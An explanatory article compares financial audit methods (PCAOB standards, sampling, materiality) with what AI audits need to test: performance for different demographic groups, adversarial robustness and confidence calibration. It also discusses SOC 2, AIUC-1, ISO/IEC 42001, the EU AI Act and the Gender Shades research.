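# What an AI audit should test beyond a financial audit: demographic performance, adversarial testing and confidence calibration

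## How financial audits work and how AI systems produce decisions

An audit is an examination of someone's claims by a person with no stake in them. In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether investors and lenders can rely on them. Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical appointment, and some regulators and customers want those systems audited too. An AI audit can borrow much of the financial auditor's method, but it also has to test how well a system works for different groups of people, how it behaves under deliberate attack and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

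### What a financial auditor checks

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits of public companies, sets the rules for those audits. Its *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* makes management responsible for the financial statements and the auditor responsible for an opinion on them. The auditor must be independent of the company both in fact and in appearance. An auditor who could judge impartially still fails this requirement if a reasonable investor, knowing all the circumstances, would conclude otherwise. The requirement matters because the company under audit normally pays the auditor's fee.

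Accounts contain more claims than they seem to. Suppose a balance sheet shows $1 million of receivables, which is money that customers owe. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, sorts what management is asserting into five categories:

- Existence or occurrence: the debts are real.
- Completeness: the company has left none out.
- Valuation or allocation: $1 million is an appropriate amount, given that some customers will never pay.
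- Rights and obligations: the company, and not somebody else, holds the right to collect.
- Presentation and disclosure: the statements classify and describe the debts properly.

One assertion can fail while the other four hold, so a test that settles one may not help the auditor judge the rest. To judge any assertion, the auditor also needs audit criteria, which are stated conditions that someone can check. For accounts, these criteria come from a financial reporting framework. In the United States, the framework is usually generally accepted accounting principles, which set rules such as when a sale counts as revenue.

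Large accounts nearly always contain some errors, and an auditor does not try to find them all. The audit is concerned with material errors, which are those whose size or kind would change the decisions of someone relying on the statements. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its test from the US Supreme Court, which calls a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. An auditor can't plan a sample with a test in that form, so the auditor has to turn it into a specific amount of money for the statements as a whole, after considering the company's earnings and other relevant factors. Some items need a lower amount, such as a deal between the company and one of its directors, where even a small misstatement may matter to investors because of the conflict of interest. The auditor then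 sets a tolerable misstatement for each account, which must be lower than the materiality level for the whole because errors that are individually too small to matter can add up.

An auditor aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material error, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who has enough appropriate evidence that the statements are fair in all material respects can give an unqualified opinion. In a qualified opinion, under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), the auditor vouches for the statements except for the effects of a particular matter. An auditor who cannot form an opinion has to say so.

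Auditors gather evidence through tests of controls and substantive tests. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment above $10,000. A test of controls checks that the procedure exists and operates. A substantive test checks the figures themselves, for example by writing to a customer to ask how much they owe. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* (2010) says that an auditor who wants to rely on a control must examine whether it would stop a material error if competent people followed it, and how it operated over the whole period of reliance. The evidence is weakest when the auditor asks staff about the control and strongest when the auditor performs it again independently.

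Neither kind of test replaces the other. An auditor who finds no wrong payments cannot infer that the approval rule works, since the clerks may just have been careful that year. Even when controls are good, the auditor still has to do substantive work on the significant accounts. Sometimes substantive tests are not enough, and the auditor has to test the controls as well. The PCAOB gives two examples, records that exist only in electronic form and accounting estimates that come from complex models.

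### Sampling, and what a sample cannot find

A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so the auditor usually checks a few and reasons from them to the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, contains a worked example. An account holds 1,000 items. The auditor takes every twentieth item, 50 in all, and finds overstatements of $3,000 among them. The sample covers 50/1,000, or 5%, of the items, so the projected overstatement for the account is

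$3,000 ÷ 0.05 = $60,000.

The auditor adds to this projection any errors from items examined individually, outside the sample, and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement. The example doesn't give a tolerable misstatement, but if it were $50,000, a projection of $60,000 would be too high. If it were $65,000, the projection would be below the limit, but so close that the auditor could hardly accept it without further work. A separate illustration in the same standard has a comfortable margin, with a balance of $1 million, a tolerable misstatement of $50,000 and a projected misstatement of $10,000. The PCAOB considers that an auditor may be reasonably assured by such a result.

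The margin matters because a sample can mislead. The more serious risk, which auditors call the risk of incorrect acceptance, is that the sample supports a clean conclusion about a balance that contains a material misstatement. If 10 of the 1,000 items are each overstated by $10,000, for a total of $100,000, and the rest are correct, a random sample of 50 will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the auditor will then project an error of zero. Auditors can reduce the risk by taking a larger sample and by separately examining every item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement on its own. The opposite mistake, incorrect rejection, is less dangerous because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account does extra work and would ordinarily discover that the account is sound.

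The arithmetic is simpler for tests of controls, because each item either followed the procedure or did not. In a PCAOB example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, a sample of 60 items with no deviations is adequate evidence that the true rate is no higher. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of drawing 60 clean items would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If the sample contains two deviations, the auditor may have to conclude that the evidence is inadequate, because a population with a 5% deviation rate produces two or fewer in 60 about 42% of the time. A deviation does not necessarily mean the accounts contain an error, since a payment without an approval signature may still be proper.

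How much risk of incorrect acceptance an auditor can allow depends on the rest of the audit. An appendix to the sampling standard has a rough model of this:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk of missing a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. IR is the risk that such a misstatement would arise without controls, CR is the risk that the controls miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other substantive procedures miss it, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. TD is the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance in the detailed test. Suppose the auditor wants AR at 5%, sets IR at its maximum of 1.0, believes the controls would catch such a misstatement half the time (CR = 0.5) and gives the other procedures a 30% chance of missing it (AP = 0.3). Then TD = 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. If the auditor doesn't rely on controls or other procedures,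 TD falls to 5% and the sample has to be much larger. The PCAOB does not intend this as a complete formula, and the result is only as exact as the auditor's judgments about the inputs.

This reasoning assumes that every item in the population could have been selected for the sample. Auditors also hand-pick items that look suspicious, are large or have a history of error. This is often a good way to find problems, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project the results to the whole population. An auditor who finds ten bad invoices among twenty suspicious ones cannot conclude that half of all invoices are bad.

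A larger sample does not help an auditor find items that are missing from the list being sampled. According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, confirming recorded receivables "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables." An auditor can write to every customer in the ledger, get a matching answer from each, and still learn nothing about a customer whose debt the company never entered. To find that debt, the auditor has to start from a source that includes the omitted items. In the PCAOB's example for sales, the auditor selects shipping documents and looks for the matching entries in the sales records. The risk of missing such debts is part of what auditors call nonsampling risk, which remains even when the auditor tests every recorded item. An amended version of the standard's paragraph on this risk takes effect on December 15, 2026, but the sentence on receivables is unchanged (PCAOB,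 2024).

### From an input to a score to a decision

Many of the AI systems that help to decide about people produce a score. Take a lender that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The system receives facts about an applicant as numbers, and a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable weights, combines them into a single number between 0 and 1. A toy model might use only two facts, the share of income that goes to existing debts (d) and the number of missed payments in the past year (m):

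z = −3 + 2d + 0.7m

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who spends half of their income on debts and missed two payments has z = −0.6 and a score of 0.35. With no missed payments, the same applicant would have z = −2 and a score of 0.12. In a real system, a training program rather than an employee would set the weights −3, 2 and 0.7. It works through past loans and adjusts the weights until the scores fit what the borrowers did as closely as possible. Large models have millions or billions of weights, and reading them does not explain why a given applicant scored high.

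The lender turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, the software flags every applicant who scores 0.30 or higher, either for refusal or for review by a loan officer. The lender can quickly change the threshold without changing the model, so the model alone is a poor guide to how the lender treats applicants. Their treatment depends on the whole production system, which consists of the model, its settings, the surrounding software and the staff who act on the flags.

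To measure how often the system is right, a tester needs an outcome label for each case, which is a recorded fact to compare with the system's output. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted. Only people who received a loan have this label, so the test excludes applicants the lender rejected. Suppose the tester runs the original applications of 1,000 past borrowers through the system at a threshold of 0.30. A "positive" result means the system predicted default.

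| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged | 70 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| System did not flag | 30 (false negatives) | 820 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 100/1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate, the share of people who repaid whom the system wrongly flagged, is 80/900, or 8.9%. The false negative rate, the share of people who defaulted whom the system failed to flag, is 30/100, or 30%. The two error rates divide by column totals, not by all 1,000 borrowers. More than half of the people flagged (80 of 150) repaid their loans, even though the false positive rate is under 9%, because people who repay outnumber people who default by nine to one.

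The base rate can distort other figures too. The system is right in 890 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 89%, but a system that never flagged anybody would reach 90%. If the lender moved into a market where only 2% of borrowers default, the same two error rates would produce 14 correct flags and about 87 wrong ones per 1,000 borrowers.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.20 the system might flag 85 of the 100 defaulters but also 165 of the 900 people who repaid. The false negative rate would fall from 30% to 15%, and the false positive rate would rise from 8.9% to about 18%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does and who bears it. The lender loses money when the system misses a default, while a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly flagged may lose the loan.

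### How language models differ

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The software usually picks each token partly at random. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3, an application submitted ten times will be declined three times on average. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, although small rounding differences can still occasionally change an answer. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what the system will do with the same input in another run.

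The output can also be open-ended. If the lender asks only for a one-word verdict, a tester can fill in the same table of counts, preferably with several runs per applicant. If the lender asks for a letter explaining a refusal, the tester has no recorded fact to compare it with. Many different letters would be acceptable, and a letter can report the right decision but give a false reason for it. Someone has to define what counts as an error, then people or another model have to grade each letter against that definition, and two careful graders may disagree about the same letter.

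## What an AI audit must test that a financial audit does not

A financial auditor could test the lender's system much as they would test an account, by sampling past decisions, comparing each with what the borrower later did, and projecting the sample's error rate onto the rest. But this method relies on some features of money that decisions about people don't share.

### Where the financial method stops short

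Errors in accounts can cancel out. If a company records one customer's debt $3,000 too high and another's $3,000 too low, total receivables are still correct, and an investor who relies on the total loses nothing. If a lender's AI system wrongly refuses a nurse a loan and wrongly approves one for a builder, the number of loans is still correct, but the builder's loan does not compensate the nurse. An auditor of the system therefore has to check how many errors it makes and whom they affect.

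The overall error rate does not answer that question. In the earlier example, the system wrongly flagged 80 of the 900 borrowers who repaid. Suppose those 900 people belong to two groups:

| | Borrowers who repaid | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 750 | 45 | 6.0% |
| Group B | 150 | 35 | 23.3% |
| Everyone | 900 | 80 | 8.9% |

With a tolerable rate of 10%, the system passes on its overall rate of 8.9%, even though it wrongly flags nearly a quarter of the creditworthy people in Group B. A larger random sample would only measure the overall rate more precisely. A sample of 60 would contain about ten people from Group B, far too few to establish their rate. Demographic performance testing therefore requires the auditor to choose the groups in advance, draw enough cases from each and set a limit for each. Financial auditors also divide large accounts into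 layers before sampling, but mainly to estimate the total more precisely, whereas demographic testing treats each group's figure as a finding.

An auditor also learns little from random sampling about people who choose their inputs to defeat the system. The applicant who scored 0.35 in the toy model could have a relative take over some of the debt for a week, which would cut the reported share of income going to debts from 0.50 to 0.37. The score would then drop to just under the threshold of 0.30 and the software would no longer flag the application, although the applicant would be no more able to repay. A sample of last year's applications will not contain this trick if nobody had thought of it then, and a broker who discovers it could make it common within a month.

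The same problem is worse in a chatbot, where the attacker can type anything. Suppose the lender's chatbot reveals another customer's details in response to one ordinary request in 100,000. A tester who tries 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but an attacker who finds wording that triggers it can use that wording repeatedly. Financial auditors also plan for dishonesty, such as forged invoices and hidden debts, but the year's transactions are over by the time they finish, while an AI system in use keeps receiving new inputs. An AI audit therefore needs adversarial testing, in which someone deliberately looks for inputs that make the system fail. The rule against projecting from hand-picked items still applies, so such a test can show that a failure exists and roughly how hard it was to find, but not how often ordinary users will meet it.

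Neither of these tests would reveal a score that is wrong as a probability. Suppose the lender's scores are accurate until a software update halves them all, and the lender halves its threshold too, from 0.30 to 0.15. The software flags the same people as before, so every count in the table stays the same, for each group and overall. The change does no harm if the lender uses scores only to sort applicants. But if it also uses them to decide how much to set aside for losses, it will expect 50 defaults per 1,000 loans and get 100. At a loss of $6,000 per default, it will have set aside $300,000 for losses of $600,000.

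A financial auditor would have a fair chance of catching that mistake, because the allowance for bad debts is a figure in the accounts. But the total can be right when the individual scores are wrong. Suppose the system gives 500 borrowers a 5% chance of default and another 500 a 15% chance. It expects 25 + 75 = 100 defaults. If 1% of the safer borrowers and 19% of the riskier ones default, the actual total is 5 + 95 = 100. The system has ranked the two groups correctly and predicted the total exactly, but a lender that sets interest rates by score would still treat the safer borrowers as five times as risky as they are. To find this error, an auditor has to test calibration by comparing predicted and actual default rates at each level of confidence.

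### What a SOC 2 report covers

Accountants already examine technology as well as accounts. Their best-known report of this kind in the United States is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls). Companies such as cloud and payroll providers commission it to show business customers that they handle data properly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a SOC 2 report can cover controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report goes only to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it.

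Processing integrity is the category closest to whether an AI system gives right answers. The AICPA's definition, as quoted by the US audit firm Linford & Co, requires processing to be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized." But the accountant examines the controls meant to make processing accurate, and a given report may not cover the category.

Audit firms have been fitting AI into the existing SOC 2 criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* does this through the general internal-control framework on which the criteria are based. The AICPA now proposes to name AI risks directly. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that an October 2026 draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, management of training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decision-making. The draft also covers prompt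 manipulation (wording an input to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). Umesh's list doesn't include calibration or results for different groups, though the point on automated decision-making might cover group results. Comments are open until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

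### Should accountants test controls or behaviour?

Some audit firms hold that they can test only the controls around an AI system. LBMC's *Can We Truly Audit AI?* says that an outside auditor cannot give reasonable assurance on the output of generative AI, because the output can vary and the auditor could never be comfortable that it is complete, accurate and free of misstatement. The auditor can still check that nobody has tampered with the company's standing instructions to the model, or that staff reviewed its output as company policy requires.

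Ben Burkett, a partner at Linford & Co, reaches a similar position by comparing neural networks with conventional software. An auditor can trace the inputs to a conventional payroll program, redo the calculation and check whether the answer matches. A neural network follows no written rule that the auditor could reapply, and it may not give the same answer twice. Burkett concludes that assurance has to come from the controls around the model, including governance, documentation, change management and human review. These controls also include the company's own testing, which should cover accuracy, unusual cases and attacks. The auditor then looks for evidence that the company did this testing.

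Another argument for this position is that controls can outlast a particular version of a model. A rule that any new model must be tested before it replaces the old one still protects customers next year, when this year's test results may be out of date. Auditors also lack agreed criteria for outputs. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY points out that people will tolerate much less error from an AI system that performs heart surgery than from one that books a vacation. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor identifies its system's risks. This later helps determine the criteria.

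I don't think the argument from variation gets as far as LBMC takes it, though.

An auditor could give an opinion on how often an AI system is wrong under stated conditions without guaranteeing that every answer is right, just as auditors of accounts do not guarantee that every invoice is right. The sampling arithmetic that auditors use for payment approvals works equally well for a model's loan decisions, whether or not anyone can explain how the model reached them. If answers vary from run to run, the tester can run each case several times and count the errors.

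Controls can also work as designed while the model produces bad results. Suppose the lender requires a committee to review error rates by group every quarter. The committee meets, reads that the false positive rate in Group B is 23.3%, records the figure in its minutes and does nothing. If the rule requires only a review, the committee has followed it. Burkett gives the example of a loan model that rejects a disproportionate number of people in certain demographics, and wants a control environment that can explain why. But an examiner who looks only at controls will learn of the disparity only if one of those controls measures it.

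Unlike a financial auditor, a SOC 2 examiner can test only controls, because the opinion in the report covers only controls. A customer could mistake it for an opinion on how the system behaves.

Direct testing is much less convincing for open-ended text, such as a letter explaining a refusal, than for decisions with an outcome label. Auditors should still test the loan decisions, and when they test open-ended text, they should state how the graders defined an error and how much they agreed.

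The large accounting firms differ in how they offer AI testing. PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance over AI controls and keeps the testing and validation of AI tools as a separate advisory service. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* describes a broader set of services, including hands-on statistical and performance testing and formal attestation. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, also in *A new frontier*, expects engagements on functionality to be more likely at companies that develop AI, while engagements at companies that use it may focus more on governance. That division would leave a gap in the lender's case, because the lender sets the threshold, not the developer.

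The reliability of a report on controls also depends on the quality of the examiner's work. Software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports in weeks or even hours and refer clients to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a source can be identical except for the client's logo. According to the article, a rushed examiner may rely too heavily on asking staff.

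### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a way to keep the discipline of a financial audit while changing what the auditor examines. In their "criterion audit," an independent outsider decides whether an AI system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The auditor first turns those requirements into conditions specific enough to support a clear yes or no on the available evidence. The design has four features:

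- The criteria are standardized and public, so readers know what the auditor measured the system against.
- The audit has a narrow objective, which is to establish compliance with the chosen law or standard or to give assurance about it.
- Auditors have standardized training and accreditation, and answer to professional rules on quality and ethics.
- The auditor publishes the results, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

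An auditor can gather evidence through direct assessment, indirect verification or both. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system, with full or supervised access to the model, or speaks to the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company does the testing and submits its evidence, and the auditor judges whether the testing was good enough and the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues see direct assessment as the better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification may be more efficient for a company that has its own audit team and many systems to cover.

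Lam and colleagues worked out a full set of criteria for New York City's law on automated hiring tools, using indirect verification. The law's only explicit testing requirement is a statistical comparison of outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. They added criteria on governance and risk assessment because they consider this comparison insufficient on its own. In one of their examples, a company's risk assessment finds that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of search results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the statistics, who can then ask whether the company's definition of "selected" accounts for page position. If it doesn't, the calculation could be arithmetically correct and still miss how the tool affects people.

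The approach is limited by the law or standard it starts from. The hiring criteria require the company to disclose the ratios between groups' selection rates but set no minimum for them. They include no adversarial or calibration test because the law requires neither. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that experts disagree about how to define fairness, that companies may try to shape audit standards in their own interests, and that AI auditors still learn mostly on the job. None of this counts against the method itself. An auditor could write equally checkable criteria for all three tests if a law or standard required them.

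### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) gives browsing the web and writing code as examples. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents, launched the certification in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

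The scheme combines an audit of controls with tests of behaviour. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, an accredited firm such as BSI assesses the company's policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC does the technical testing. Fieldguide (2026), whose own agents are certified under the scheme, says that the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and that testers repeat them at least quarterly. Of the three tests, AIUC-1 therefore centres on adversarial testing. Quarterly testing matters because an agent can change a great deal between annual audits. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

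In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC. They call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination, which covers the accountant's work on controls, with AIUC-1 certification, which adds technical tests and quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai calls it a promising step, but she runs the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor and has a commercial interest in the offering's success.

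According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent," so the company seeking the certificate decides what the tests cover by choosing which agent to submit and the tools, data and setting in which it runs. A customer who uses the same agent with different tools might get little benefit from the certificate. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. In the safety and society areas, many controls call for judgment, and documents alone can sometimes satisfy the requirements.

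Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That is a reasonable answer for failures that lead to insurance claims, but it is weaker when an agent wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns of the error, because no one will file a claim.

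ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization governs its AI. Outside organizations accredit the bodies that issue its certificates, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own scheme. The standard sets no error rate that a particular system must meet. A lender could therefore be certified while its loan model produced the results in the table above, provided that the lender had a sound process for finding and handling such problems. Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for AIUC-1, suggests that companies pursue both certificates in parallel because some of the controls overlap.

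### Which of the three tests the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its testing duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to use data that sufficiently represents the people on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. Together, these articles come close to requiring demographic performance testing, but they do not create a general duty to measure error rates for every affected group.

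Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics they use. The article doesn't name adversarial testing as the way to show that a system can withstand such attempts, although it is hard to see how a provider could do so convincingly without it. Article 55 explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," a category aimed at the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing. None of these articles mentions calibration, so a provider could declare a calibration measure among its accuracy metrics but doesn't have to.

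The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Under the Act's 2024 text, the rules for most high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an auditor should check the current version of the Act for the date.

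For US banks, the long-standing reference is SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk. Supervisors have been reconsidering that guidance too, so a bank's auditor needs to check what now applies. Under the 2011 letter, banks were expected to have people who did not build a model validate it, test it under unusual conditions and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. Lam and colleagues class this as internal audit because the bank evaluates itself. The letter did not include tests by demographic group, which in US lending are a matter for anti-discrimination law, and testing a model under unusual conditions is not the same as having someone attack it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the closest any of these rules comes to a calibration test, but how close depends on the level of detail. A bank that compared only totals would find nothing wrong with the 1,000 loans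 described earlier, for which the system predicted 100 defaults and 100 borrowers defaulted.

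## Measuring performance for different demographic groups

Calculating the lender's error rates for Group A and Group B took only simple arithmetic. Most of the work in a demographic performance test is deciding beforehand which errors to count and for whom, and working out afterward how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### From the decision to the test set

The tester first identifies the decision, the harm it can do and who would suffer that harm. The person harmed may not be the one whose data goes into the system. When police search a database of custody photos for a match to an unknown suspect's photo, a wrong match can bring suspicion on someone in the database who looks similar. In the lender's case, a wrong refusal harms the applicant, so the tester should count wrong flags among creditworthy applicants.

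The choice of groups depends on the harm and the law that applies. Sex, race, age and disability are the usual starting points, but a system that processes speech should also be tested by accent, and a chatbot by language. Testing one trait at a time can miss a large disparity. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of white men and 5% of Black women, but 15% of white women and 15% of Black men. If the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 10% for men, for women, for white people and for Black people. To find the disparity, the tester has to examine intersections, which are groups that combine two or more traits. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends evaluating a model on the full set of traits even if its developer used fewer in training.

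The test set should contain the kinds of cases the system handles in use, with enough from each group to measure its performance. A random sample seldom does both, so testers take extra cases from small groups, then weight each group by its true share when they calculate overall performance. These steps require records of who belongs to which group, which often don't exist.

Each case also needs an outcome label, and labels can be skewed before the system makes any prediction. If the lender gives customers at one branch an extra month to catch up on payments, those customers will have fewer recorded defaults than customers elsewhere under the same financial strain. In the test, the branch's leniency will then look like a difference between borrowers. A tester should find out how each label came about and whether the process was the same for every group.

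### Selection rates and error gaps

A selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. The common comparisons between groups use either selection rates or the two error rates defined earlier:

| Measure | Formula | Harm it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | A group gets fewer of the loans, jobs or places, whether or not the predictions are right |
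| False positive gap | false positive rate in B − false positive rate in A | The system wrongly flags people in one group more often |
| False negative gap | false negative rate in B − false negative rate in A | The system misses true cases in one group more often |

A tester can compute an impact ratio as soon as the system has made its decisions, because the ratio requires no outcome labels. However, it doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Testers can use the error gaps for that, but only for people whose outcomes are known.

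Whether a gap in false positives or false negatives matters more depends on what "positive" means. In the lender's system, a positive is a predicted default, so a false positive can lead the lender to reject a creditworthy applicant. In a system that looks for cancer, a false negative is usually worse for the patient. The tester should choose the main measure before seeing any results, based on which error does more harm, because a system generally cannot perform equally on every measure when base rates differ between groups.

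The best-known threshold for an impact ratio is the US four-fifths rule. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission used it in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, this is only a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

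There is no statistical reason to set the threshold at exactly 0.8, and the impact ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a fraud check clears 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold, even though the check stops women five times as often as men.

### How much a sample can establish

Suppose a system selects 200 of 500 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. But another sample from the same system would give a somewhat different ratio. A 95% interval shows how different it might be. For a ratio, testers usually compute the interval on a logarithmic scale:

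standard error = √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/500) = 0.162

interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.162) = 0.55 to 1.03

The interval includes values on both sides of 0.8, so the sample can't establish whether the selection rates comply with the rule. An auditor who reports a failure overstates the evidence, as does a company that reports a pass because the difference "is not statistically significant." Ten times as many people with the same selection rates would give an interval of 0.68 to 0.83, which still includes 0.8. The sample would need about 14,600 people for the upper end to fall to 0.8.

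An auditor who wants to give positive assurance should therefore check whether the whole interval lies above the limit, which puts the burden of a small sample on the company seeking the opinion.

The gap between two groups' error rates is one rate minus the other. The lender's system wrongly flagged 35 of 150 creditworthy borrowers in Group B (23.3%) and 45 of 750 in Group A (6%), so the gap in false positive rates is 17.3 percentage points.

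standard error = √(0.233 × 0.767 ÷ 150 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 750) = 0.036

The 95% interval is about 10 to 24 points, so chance is a poor explanation for this gap. The same 1,000 borrowers provide much weaker evidence about missed defaults, because only 100 of them defaulted. If the system missed 23 of 70 defaulters in Group A and 7 of 30 in Group B, the false negative gap would be −9.5 points, with an interval from −28 to +9, which is too wide to show which group has the higher rate.

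### Intersections and false alarms

To measure an error rate near 10% to within 3 points either way, a tester needs about 385 people in each group. Every added trait multiplies the number of groups:

| Traits tested together | Groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 770 |
| Sex and ethnicity (4) | 8 | 3,080 |
| Sex, ethnicity and age (3) | 24 | 9,240 |
| Sex, ethnicity, age and disability (2) | 48 | 18,480 |

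These totals apply only if the tester can find equal numbers for every group. If the smallest group makes up 0.5% of applicants and the tester samples at random, the tester needs about 77,000 people to get 385 from that group. Measuring a false positive rate also requires all 385 to be actual negatives, such as borrowers who repaid.

When testers cannot find enough people in some groups, they sometimes merge those groups, which may combine people whom the system treats very differently. They can also use a statistical model that pulls each small group's estimate toward the pattern in related groups. This makes the estimates less noisy but can hide a group that differs from the others. Reporting the small group separately, with a wide uncertainty interval, is often more honest.

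Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester who makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that the system treats identically has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. But a stricter test misses more real gaps. A reasonable compromise is to pick a few main comparisons in advance and treat any other gap as tentative until it is checked on fresh data.

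### Finding the cause: Gender Shades

Once a tester is confident that a gap is real, they need to find its cause, because the remedy depends on it. Research on facial analysis software shows how easily a tester can guess the wrong cause.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained too many lighter-skinned people, especially men, so they built their own from photos of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each person's skin type on a scale that dermatologists use, then compared four groups defined by skin type and gender. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing would be right half the time on this task (MIT Media Lab,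 *Gender Shades* page).

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested whether skin colour caused the accuracy gap reported in *Gender Shades*. Changing only the skin tone in photos barely affected the classifications, so a developer who responded to *Gender Shades* by brightening dark photos would probably have fixed very little. Cropping out the hair did not explain the gap either. The remaining evidence pointed to differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the classifiers relied heavily on makeup as a sign of a woman's face.

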